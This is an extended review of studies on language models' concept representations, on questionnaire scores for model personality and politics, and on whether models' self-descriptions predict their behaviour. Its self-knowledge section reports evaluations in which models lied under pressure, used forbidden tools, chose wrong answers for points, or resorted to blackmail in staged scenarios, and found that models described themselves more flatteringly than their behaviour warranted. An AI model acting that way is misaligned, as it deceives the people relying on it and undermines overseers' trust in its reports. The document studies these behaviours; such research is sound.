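Newer research casts doubt on the claim that context reorganises a model's concepts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3. They gave it descriptions and asked for the matching words. For example, both "Earth's natural satellite" and a description of a glowing round object in the night sky should lead to "moon". Each prompt included between 1 and 120 solved examples. With 24 examples, the model produced the exact word for 89% of a large set of everyday objects.

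The researchers then recorded the model's internal representation of each described object and calculated how similar every object was to every other. They repeated this with different examples in the prompt. The pattern of similarities after 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after one example and at 0.97 with the pattern after 24. So the relations among the concepts changed little, even though the text before each description was different.

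The same representations also predicted several kinds of human judgment. The table compares them with FastText, an older program that, like word2vec, gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

| Human judgment | Llama-3 | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| How similar two words are (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Which of three objects is the odd one out | 52% | 43% |
| Which category an object belongs to | 91% | 78% |

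Llama-3's representations also did well on features. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The odd-one-out result is weaker. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and people differ enough that no prediction could be right more than about 68% of the time. The representations did worst when people had relied on colour or texture, which is plausible for a model that had learned only from text.

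These results show that one structure can support judgments about similarity, categories and features. However, the researchers calculated those judgments from the model's representations instead of having the model make them. They also measured stability by varying the examples within a single task, so they didn't repeat the test that GPT-3 failed. Xu and colleagues say that models do not necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text. A model could therefore contain a stable structure and still give incoherent answers.

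### Similar words inside, different answers outside

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal representations with their answers to prompts on the same task, choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a first word. They tested 32 models with up to 9 billion parameters on 2,539 of these triplets, each judged by at least 17 people. For the internal measure, they fed each word to the model by itself and checked which option's representation was closer to that of the first word. For the prompted measure, they asked the model which option was closer in meaning. The table shows how often each method matched the majority of people, for some of the models trained to follow instructions. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

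| Model | Representations | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma2-2B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |

An average person matched the majority 82% of the time. The smallest models' representations came close to this, but their answers were no better than guesses. In an extreme case, the representations of four OpenELM models from Apple matched people on 77% to 81% of triplets, but their answers scored zero because the models almost never replied in the required form. A researcher who had only the answers would have badly underestimated what these models had learned.

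The internal scores are somewhat generous because they come from each model's best-scoring layer. Equal scores also don't prove that a model's answers come from its representations. If two methods each match people 82% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 30% of the triplets.

The study takes its title from the triplet "cat", "rat" and "meow". Most people said that "cat" was closer to "meow", but in every model without instruction training, the representation of "cat" was closer to that of "rat". People likewise matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models matched it with "dishwasher". The similarity between cats and rats is taxonomic (they are the same kind of thing), and the similarity between cats and meowing is associative (they go together).

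People chose the associated word, while the models' representations favoured the word for the same kind of thing. This seems the reverse of the worry about shrimp and "side", but it is weak evidence that the models sort by concept, because "cat" and "rat" can replace each other in many sentences, and a program can learn that from text alone, as word2vec does. "Meow" often appears near "cat" but seldom in its place. The models may therefore have relied on which words can replace each other, which is a different linguistic relation from association, rather than on a conceptual relation.

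Linhardt and colleagues also say they have too few examples to draw a strong conclusion. They picked these triplets because the models disagreed with people on them, so the examples can't show how common the pattern is. In one triplet, the models matched "surfboard" with "toothbrush" while people chose "pier", which doesn't suggest that the models have a firm grasp of kinds.

### When the task should change the answer

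The question in that study doesn't specify which kind of similarity it is about. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did specify it in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*. They used 46 round items, 21 of them fruits and vegetables and 25 of them human-made objects. Large and small items were about equally common in both groups, so size didn't predict kind. People and three models judged triplets of these items by size or by kind. The models also answered a neutral question that asked only which item was most similar.

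The table gives the Procrustes correlations between the models' maps and people's. These are not squared, so they look higher than the earlier figures.

| Model | Neutral question, people's kind map | Neutral question, people's size map | Asked about kind, people's kind map | Asked about size, people's size map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
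| Gemma-2 27B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

With the neutral question, all three models tended to choose by kind. Asking about size made them better at choosing the item more similar in size, but only the largest model's map moved clearly closer to people's size map. Qwen's map moved further away.

People's size maps differ from their kind maps, so the same difference in a model doesn't make it incoherent. A structure that never changed with the question would be useless for a task like packing a shopping basket. Comparing a model's answers across tasks therefore requires either tasks that ask for the same sort of similarity or a human baseline that shows how much the answers ought to change. The best feature of Suresh and colleagues' design is that it had a human baseline. The problem in the size condition is that the models' answers changed, but not to the arrangement that people use.

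### No repetition on a current model

GPT-3 and the FLAN models are several generations old. A limited search of work since January 2025 found no repeat of the three-task design on a newer model. The closest study is *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), largely by the same group as the original study. It collected 35,000 triplet judgments about 128 objects, such as lions and banjos, from each of 77 open models.

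Models trained to follow instructions produced maps much closer to people's, while the number of parameters had little effect. Linhardt's team found that this training also brought the internal representations of some models closer to human judgments, by more than 10 percentage points in the Qwen family. The training may therefore do more than make models better at answering the question.

The 77 models did only the triplet task, so the study can't show whether any of them would produce the same map from features or ratings. A repeat study could use the same 128 objects, which would test much more than the division between animals and tools. It should collect several ratings for each pair and compare the maps within categories as well as between them. If a current model's maps still differed while people's maps of the same objects matched, that would be considerably stronger evidence against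 a conceptual core than the GPT-3 results.

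## What do questionnaires measure when a model fills them in?

In the three-task study, GPT-3's similarity ratings agreed least with its other answers. A questionnaire consists entirely of ratings, which researchers combine into a score for something like extraversion or left-wing economic views.

### From statements to a score

Many researchers have given models the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

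Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sent each statement to the model in a separate request, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The model had to reply with a single number from 0 to 3. They repeated the whole test four times at a temperature of 0.5, which lets the answers vary a little. Each answer to a statement is worth a fixed number of points. The researchers averaged the points over the four runs, added them up over the 18 economic statements, and converted the total:

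economic position = (total points) / 8 + 0.38

Negative scores are on the left and positive ones on the right. A second scale uses 43 social statements and runs from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive). One statement counts towards neither scale.

Personality questionnaires are simpler to score. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short self-descriptions, such as "is talkative", which respondents rate from 1 to 5. The descriptions cover extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Agreeing with some of them counts against the trait, so researchers reverse those ratings before averaging.

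Psychologists then ask whether the score is reliable, meaning that it stays about the same when nothing relevant has changed. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. A score should be similar when the same respondent takes the test again, and when the questions have different wording but the same meaning. Answers to statements about the same trait should also agree with each other, which is called internal consistency. The usual measure of it is Cronbach's alpha:

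α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σ Var(xᵢ) / Var(Σ xᵢ))

Here k is the number of statements and xᵢ is the rating of statement i. If respondents who rate one statement highly also rate the others highly, the variance of their totals is much larger than the sum of the separate variances, and α is close to 1.

Factor structure is the pattern of which answers go together. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, factor analysis puts the two statements under one factor. People's answers to the Big Five Inventory form roughly five factors. Lin reports that this structure fits models' answers poorly.

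A reliable score can still lack construct validity. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but doesn't show how hot the water is. A score is valid only if the respondent has the property the test is meant to measure and differences in that property cause the differences in scores.

### A preference for the letter A

Survey researchers have long known that the order of the options affects people's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this effect in 43 models, from small early ones to GPT-4. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from a survey by the U.S. Census Bureau, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They read the probabilities that the model gave to the labels "A", "B" and so on, then repeated each question with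 the options in different orders. A model's bias towards the first label is

A-bias = P(the model picks "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options and the probability is an average over the different orders. A model that responds only to the content of the options should score 0.

Every model had a substantial A-bias, favouring the letter "A" even when it labelled a later option, whereas people tend to favour whichever option comes first. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in chat models as in base models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested other changes to questions that affect people's answers, such as turning a choice between two options into a statement to agree with. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that it also found that the models' biases were generally unlike people's.

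Averaging a model's answers over the different orders of the options removes the bias, but there may be little else in the answers. Suppose a model picks "A" over "B" 90% of the time, whatever the options are. It will answer "male" 90% of the time when that option comes first and 10% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. After this correction, the base models' answers were split almost evenly on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no.

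The finding affects earlier studies that compared models' answers with those of different groups to see whose views a model represents. If a model spreads its answers evenly, it will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship in opinion surveys that others had used, so it is not limited to questions about sex or health insurance, where an even split could be a reasonable answer because a program has neither. In the largest models, however, those above 70 billion parameters, instruction training tended to bring the answers closer to the census.

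### Making a model choose

Chat models often decline to choose an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models with and without such a prompt.

Without it, three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave usable answers to 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 said that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals to answer.

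The researchers then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that the user would lose his job and his grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 complied with most of these, while GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not the ones that mentioned a lost job.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, we can't draw conclusions about the model from the side it takes. This is a little too strong, because a forced answer could still reveal a leaning, and psychologists sometimes force choices on people for that reason. But ordinary users rarely force a model to choose, and when Röttger and colleagues asked for open-ended replies instead, the models' positions changed again.

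The forced answers also depended on the wording of the question. The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on", and tested the two models that complied most often. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral switched on 14. GPT-3.5's position on the economic and social scales moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which is farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020.

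The researchers used temperature 0, so these contradictions aren't sampling noise. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado that found that models lean in the same direction on different political tests. A claim that a model gives left-leaning answers is therefore much safer than a claim about its exact position.

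### The same test in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. They first used the official translations of the Political Compass, then a machine translation of the English version. Finally, they reworded all three versions by machine-translating them into German and back. The table gives some of the differences between languages. A positive number means the model was further right, or more authoritarian, in the first language than in English.

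| Model and scale | Languages | Official version | Machine translation | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic | Spanish − English | 2.125 | 2.656 | −0.031 |
| GPT-3.5, economic | French − English | 4.781 | 5.625 | 2.594 |
| GPT-3.5, social | French − English | 4.179 | 3.487 | 3.821 |
| GPT-4o, social | French − English | −2.410 | −2.000 | −2.423 |
| GPT-5.2, economic | French − English | −1.719 | −1.625 | −3.062 |
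| Mistral Large, social | French − English | −2.038 | −2.269 | −1.667 |
| Qwen-2.5, economic | Spanish − English | 0.000 | 0.594 | −1.469 |

With the official version, GPT-3.5 seemed much further to the right in Spanish than in English. A new Spanish translation made no difference, but rewording eliminated the gap. Rewording also created a gap for Qwen-2.5, which had shown none.

A likely reason is that the English answers changed. Rewording the English statements moved four of the five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 units. If the Spanish answers changed less, the Spanish score would look further left by comparison, even though nothing about Spanish had caused the difference.

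The French results held up better. GPT-3.5 remained far to the right of its English position, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large remained more libertarian in French. The language of a test can therefore affect the results beyond the choice of words, though not always. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences across five European languages in responses to statements from voting guides.

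Changing a questionnaire's language can change how models rank against one another. When the language changed from English to Spanish or French, four or five of the ten possible pairs of the five models switched order, although some of those pairs had started with nearly equal scores. All five models stayed on the economic left in every language.

### The case for questionnaires

The best-known defence of these tests comes from Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), who gave two personality questionnaires to 18 models and collected more than half a million answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) summarises their results. For the largest models trained to follow instructions, trait scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks. When a prompt assigned a model a personality, the text it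 wrote also changed as expected.

These results show that large models' answers aren't random, and that a model can connect a trait's name with appropriate behaviour. But we would expect strong agreement between two personality tests if a model recognises the trait in both. An actor can also play an extravert convincingly, which tells us little about how extraverted the actor is.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then looked for the combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 47.1% of the variance. Its correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5 with 32 of the 45 scores.

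Random answers would not produce a pattern that strong, so models must differ in some systematic way. But a single tendency affects tests of empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty, so it is unlikely to reflect the separate traits those tests are named for.

To find out what it was, the researchers had three psychology students rate 300 of the statements. Models high on the component tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. They also had the models answer as a typical human, and calculated for each statement

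π = (variance between models, no role given) / (variance between models, answering as a human)

A value above 1 means that models disagreed more when they had no role. A score that gave these statements the most weight correlated with the component at 0.86. The questionnaires therefore probably measured, in part, how readily each model claims experiences such as inner speech. The students' ratings explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly statements were linked to the component.

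### Can a model tell what a statement is testing?

People taking a personality test for a job often give answers that make them look good. Salecha and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in models. According to Contreras's summary, scores moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as a model answered more statements, and the effect was stronger in more capable models. The models seemed to detect that they were taking a test. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents earlier answers from accumulating, but the purpose of a single statement can still be obvious.

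Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, use the term "item transparency" for how plainly a question's wording reveals the trait it measures. (This is not the Song who studied introspection about grammar.) A statement about having "a forgiving nature" clearly concerns agreeableness. A question about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend also bears on agreeableness, but less obviously.

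The study compared eight open models' questionnaire scores with their responses to everyday questions. It used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, advice columns and forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. The researchers had tagged a reply with a trait if people who scored high on that trait tended to identify with the reply.

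The models didn't rate anything in this part of the study. For each question s, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write each reply r. The model's score for trait c was then

score(c) = average over questions s of [average of log P(r | s) over the replies r tagged with c]

A model that tends to write agreeable replies should give them higher probabilities. Song and colleagues used these scores to rank ten values, such as benevolence and power, and separately the Big Five traits. For each set, they compared the rankings with those from a long and a short questionnaire. The table gives the average correlation between rankings.

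| Comparison | Values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Everyday replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Everyday replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The models' scores on different questionnaires matched each other much better than they matched the replies the models were likely to give. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they would identify with, so the mismatch in models isn't simply due to the two methods measuring unrelated things.

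The models also named the trait behind a questionnaire statement far more accurately than the one behind an everyday reply. Their average F score ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 for the four questionnaires and was 0.09 for the replies. To test whether recognizing the trait made the models' answers more consistent, the researchers rewrote 84 statements to make their traits less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

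On the Big Five Inventory, the trait a statement belonged to explained 49% of the variation in ratings before the rewriting and 24% after it. On the values questionnaire the figure fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. The effect of instruction training was also linked to recognition. Training raised the figure for the original values statements from 42% to 61% but made no difference to the rewritten ones.

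This is good evidence that models' consistency on the Big Five Inventory depends partly on recognising the trait. The rewriting may have changed other things too. For example, a model could reject the new statement, about going on talking when everyone else has finished, because it is unflattering.

The reply scores also depend on wording, since a long or oddly worded reply has a low probability even if the model would readily express the same attitude in other words. Adjusting for length left the main result unchanged, but the scores are still based on five fixed replies, and a model might write none of them. Scoring replies is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but it doesn't show what the model would actually write.

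### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps the questionnaires fail because they cover the wrong traits. Extraversion is one way people differ, and models might differ in other ways, such as how often they refuse harmless requests. Contreras tested this by writing a questionnaire about models' own behaviour and checking the answers against what the models did.

He began with twelve tendencies that researchers had observed in models, including flattery, excessive refusal and unrequested detail. For each, he wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with four possible responses each, for a total of 300 items. He worded the statements to describe visible behaviour ("I tend to") rather than feelings. He gave every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

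Factor analysis of the statements from the first 15 runs gave five factors, and 100 of the 240 statements fitted one of them clearly. Contreras repeated the analysis on the other 15 runs and compared the results using Tucker's congruence:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are how strongly statement i is linked to the factor in the two halves. A value of 1 means the two patterns match exactly, and psychologists treat them as equivalent at 0.95 or above. The questionnaire was very reliable by these standards, since all five factors reached at least 0.957 and alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

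To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave the models a chance to show these tendencies, and collected five replies to each request from every model. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the 2,500 replies. Three language models also rated the replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. Contreras then tested whether the models that claimed more of a tendency also showed more of it.

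| Factor | What a high scorer claims to do | Self-report and people's ratings | Model judges and people's ratings | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt, organise and engage | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | stay within the request, withhold judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | refuse ambiguous requests, be cautious | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
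| Boldness | be original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain a correlation this low. The highest correlation even a perfect questionnaire could be expected to have with a noisy measure is the square root of that measure's reliability. For guardedness this limit is √0.62, or about 0.79, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. People and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but the models' own descriptions matched neither group's judgments.

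Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it much less guarded than average. Both self-descriptions were wrong, even though they were stable averages over 30 runs.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest value the ratings allowed. But with only 25 models, the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so the true correlation could be zero. Models that called themselves wordy didn't clearly write more words (r = 0.12), but they were somewhat more likely to add offers of further help (r = 0.35). The statements may therefore have reflected such extra material better than length.

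On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated much more strongly with model judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). A developer who checked the questionnaire using only model judges could have concluded that this part worked. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

The study's twenty requests can't cover everything a model does, and a model that is cautious about medicine may not be cautious about poetry. The study also compares models with each other, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict when it will be cautious. Still, it's hard to attribute the mismatch to human personality traits, since this questionnaire didn't use them.

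Contreras suggests that further training of a base model teaches it to describe a helpful assistant coherently, without making the description match its behaviour. The rating format may also contribute. On the same twelve tendencies, models that gave higher ratings to statements describing a behaviour were no more likely than others to choose that behaviour in the questionnaire's short scenarios (an average correlation of −0.07).

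Other kinds of test have predicted behaviour better. Lin describes a 2025 study in which Ma and colleagues adapted a psychological test of automatic associations to measure whether models respond positively or negatively to 5,000 neutral words. The scores correlated at more than 0.85 with how positive or negative the models' writing was. Models can therefore have stable tendencies, at least in the tone of their writing, that researchers can measure without relying on the models' self-descriptions.

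## When a model describes itself, is the description about that model?

Contreras's models described themselves consistently, but the descriptions mostly didn't match their behaviour. The models may have been describing AI assistants in general, since training text contains a great deal about them. A model that draws on this text will give much the same answer each time someone asks a question such as whether it would back down when a user objects. Repeating the question won't reveal that the answer is about assistants in general, and the answer may even be right if the model happens to behave like most others.

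Researchers can check whether a model's self-description is about that model by comparing it with answers about AI agents in general (the generic-subject control) and with other models' descriptions of themselves. If the model has knowledge specific to itself, its self-description should predict its behaviour better than those other answers do.

### Predicting measured behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar made both comparisons with nine evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six came from three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without a reasoning step before the answer.

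Each evaluation has several conditions, each with a measured rate. In the test of giving in to users, the conditions are exam subjects, with 20 questions in each. Because the score is a correlation between predicted and measured rates, a model can score well by predicting higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even if all its percentages are too low. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero.

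Twenty questions give only a rough rate, so Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the noise would allow. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71. They also chose their prompts using one part of the data and wrote down their main claims before scoring the rest.

When a model saw only a description of the situation, its answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour better than its answers about itself (+0.16 against +0.04). When the researchers also gave each model its own measured rates on other conditions, its predictions about itself improved to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28. Claude might be a better analyst, so the researchers also had the six smaller models read one another's records. These models predicted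 their own behaviour about as well as each other's (+0.24 against +0.25).

In the most generous version, the model saw the exact test items. The table gives the correlations with its measured behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when a user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
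| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Treating demographic groups differently in decisions such as loans | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
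| Passing that customer to a human agent | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die in staged scenarios | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The last column also has an advantage, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers at a time with each model's behaviour. In that test, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

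A model's answers about AI agents in general fit its own behaviour only very slightly better than they fit other models' behaviour. If the model had answered by working out what it would do itself, the difference should have been distinct. It would then have been using self-knowledge, even though the question didn't ask about the model itself.

Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the descriptions for the six smaller models so that "you" did not appear before the final question, but left the test items unchanged. With the items in view, the question about the model itself then scored +0.37 and the general question scored +0.38.

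### Where models differ

A tie between the two questions is evidence against self-knowledge only if the models behave differently from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is specific to it:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool were 0.8 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 0.21. The other models' behaviour would account for the remaining 79% of the variation that can be measured reliably.

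For exam questions the share was only about 0.04, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. A model with perfect self-knowledge and one that knew only which subjects are hard for AI would make nearly the same predictions. The near-tie between 0.43 and 0.40 is therefore weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge. The same applies to choosing wrong answers for points, where the share was about 0.10.

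The share was 0.76 for the demographic decisions, so there was much more for a model to know about itself. Each decision is also a yes or no, and the model saw everything it had to decide on. The two questions still tied at 0.26, which makes this the most convincing null result in the study. The answers predicted a little that the other models' average behaviour did not, but that could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

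In the airline tests, which also had high shares, the question about the model itself did better than the general one by about 0.2. Other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better, so this advantage doesn't show self-knowledge. Each airline test had only seven conditions, so these correlations are very uncertain. The model also saw only the opening of a long exchange with a customer and may have failed to predict how the rest would go.

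A high share doesn't guarantee that a model has anything it could report, because some of its peculiarities may be stable and still be impossible for it to describe.

### More flattering answers about "you"

The models answered differently when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When the models could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. On the demographic decisions, where neither a high nor a low rate is flattering, the two sets of predictions were almost the same.

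The models may also have interpreted the two questions differently. "Would you do this?" can be a request for a policy, and "never" is a natural answer to that, while a question about AI agents in general calls for an estimate. In the rewording experiment, 72% of the smaller models' answers about themselves were exactly zero. The share fell to 49% when only the subject of the final question changed. But a habit of answering "never" wouldn't explain why the models predicted higher exam scores for themselves.

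Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so they treat it as descriptive. The general question also didn't make predictions more accurate. Predictions from a description alone were off by 27 points on average with the general question, compared with 25 with the question about the model itself. The general question removed most of the understatement but sometimes led to overstatement.

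### Frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that larger models describe themselves more accurately than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that consisted only of short text exchanges, the frontier models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

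When shown the exact items, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the smaller ones 0.32. The frontier models scored no lower when asked about AI agents in general, and their answers matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. So any improvement was probably in predicting AI assistants in general.

Some frontier models never misbehaved on certain evaluations, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. These models may be safer, or they may have recognised the tests, and the study can't show which.

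### Telling a model that it is another model

The flattering answers could reflect something about the model, or they could depend on the name the prompt gives it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) separated these explanations in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* by giving models false identities.

In a word-association task, researchers gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of strongly positive and negative words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o matched the words in GPT's favour 98% of the time when the other name was Gemini. Through the interface for programmers, it did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

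The researchers suspected that the second version had not been told its own name. On the website, OpenAI places a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions that apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The researchers therefore added one line to the system prompt, giving either the model's real name or the rival's. The table shows how often the model matched words in favour of its real name.

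| Model and rival | Told its real name | Told that it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference followed the name rather than the model, reversing in three of the four comparisons and falling to about chance in the other. It even followed the name of an invented model, "Kingo", which had no reputation for the models to learn. The main tests used models that are now old, but Lehr and colleagues found a similar pattern in four families of open models. In those models, the false name sometimes only weakened the preference.

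The name also affected judgments that users might rely on. When GPT-4o was named ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When it was named Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The models favoured the option that matched their assigned name in 20 of 24 such tests of candidates and products.

The presence of a name alone can't explain this, because "You are not ChatGPT" didn't have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT". Lehr and colleagues also argue against role-play as an explanation, since telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the preference. That test is less convincing, because a model could play a character called ChatGPT and still fail to follow an instruction to be unbiased.

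In another version, the models had no assigned name, chose between words such as "me" and "them", and matched the positive words with "me". Lehr and colleagues interpret this as a basic association between the self and good things. The models could also have learned an association between the words themselves, from text in which people write more kindly about themselves than about "them".

Whichever explanation is right, a single line of text can determine which model a language model favours. The favourable part of a self-description may therefore come from the identity given in the prompt and contain no information about the model's own behaviour.

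### Ratings of internal states

Researchers and developers also ask models how they are doing, for instance how happy they are on a scale from 0 to 9. They can't check the answer by counting a behaviour, so they need another measure of the model's state.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, computed a score for wellbeing from models' activations. They instructed a model to respond happily and then sadly, and used the difference between its average activations in the two cases as a direction. The score is the position of later activations along that direction. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. To check the directions, they pushed the activations along each one and had a second model judge the resulting text. The second model identified the intended state with a median accuracy of 82%.

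The researchers tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 100 conversations of ten turns each. At every turn, they calculated the score for the model's latest reply, then asked the model for a rating and calculated the score again at the start of its answer. When the score for the reply was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For the score at the start of the answer, the difference was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations.

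The question moved the scores by about three standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the last reply moved them as much. So the rating mostly tracked activations that the question had already altered, whereas a researcher would want to know the state before the question. Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding scores fell.

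Pushing the activations along a direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings reflected something about the activations. But they were hardly specific to the state in question. For each of the 32 combinations of model and state, the researchers checked which of the four scores the rating tracked best. It was the score for the state being rated in nine cases, and chance would give eight.

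The ratings weren't very specific to the model either. Its ratings of its own state were associated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user's state as with its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished better between themselves and the user, but their ratings didn't track their own earlier states any better.

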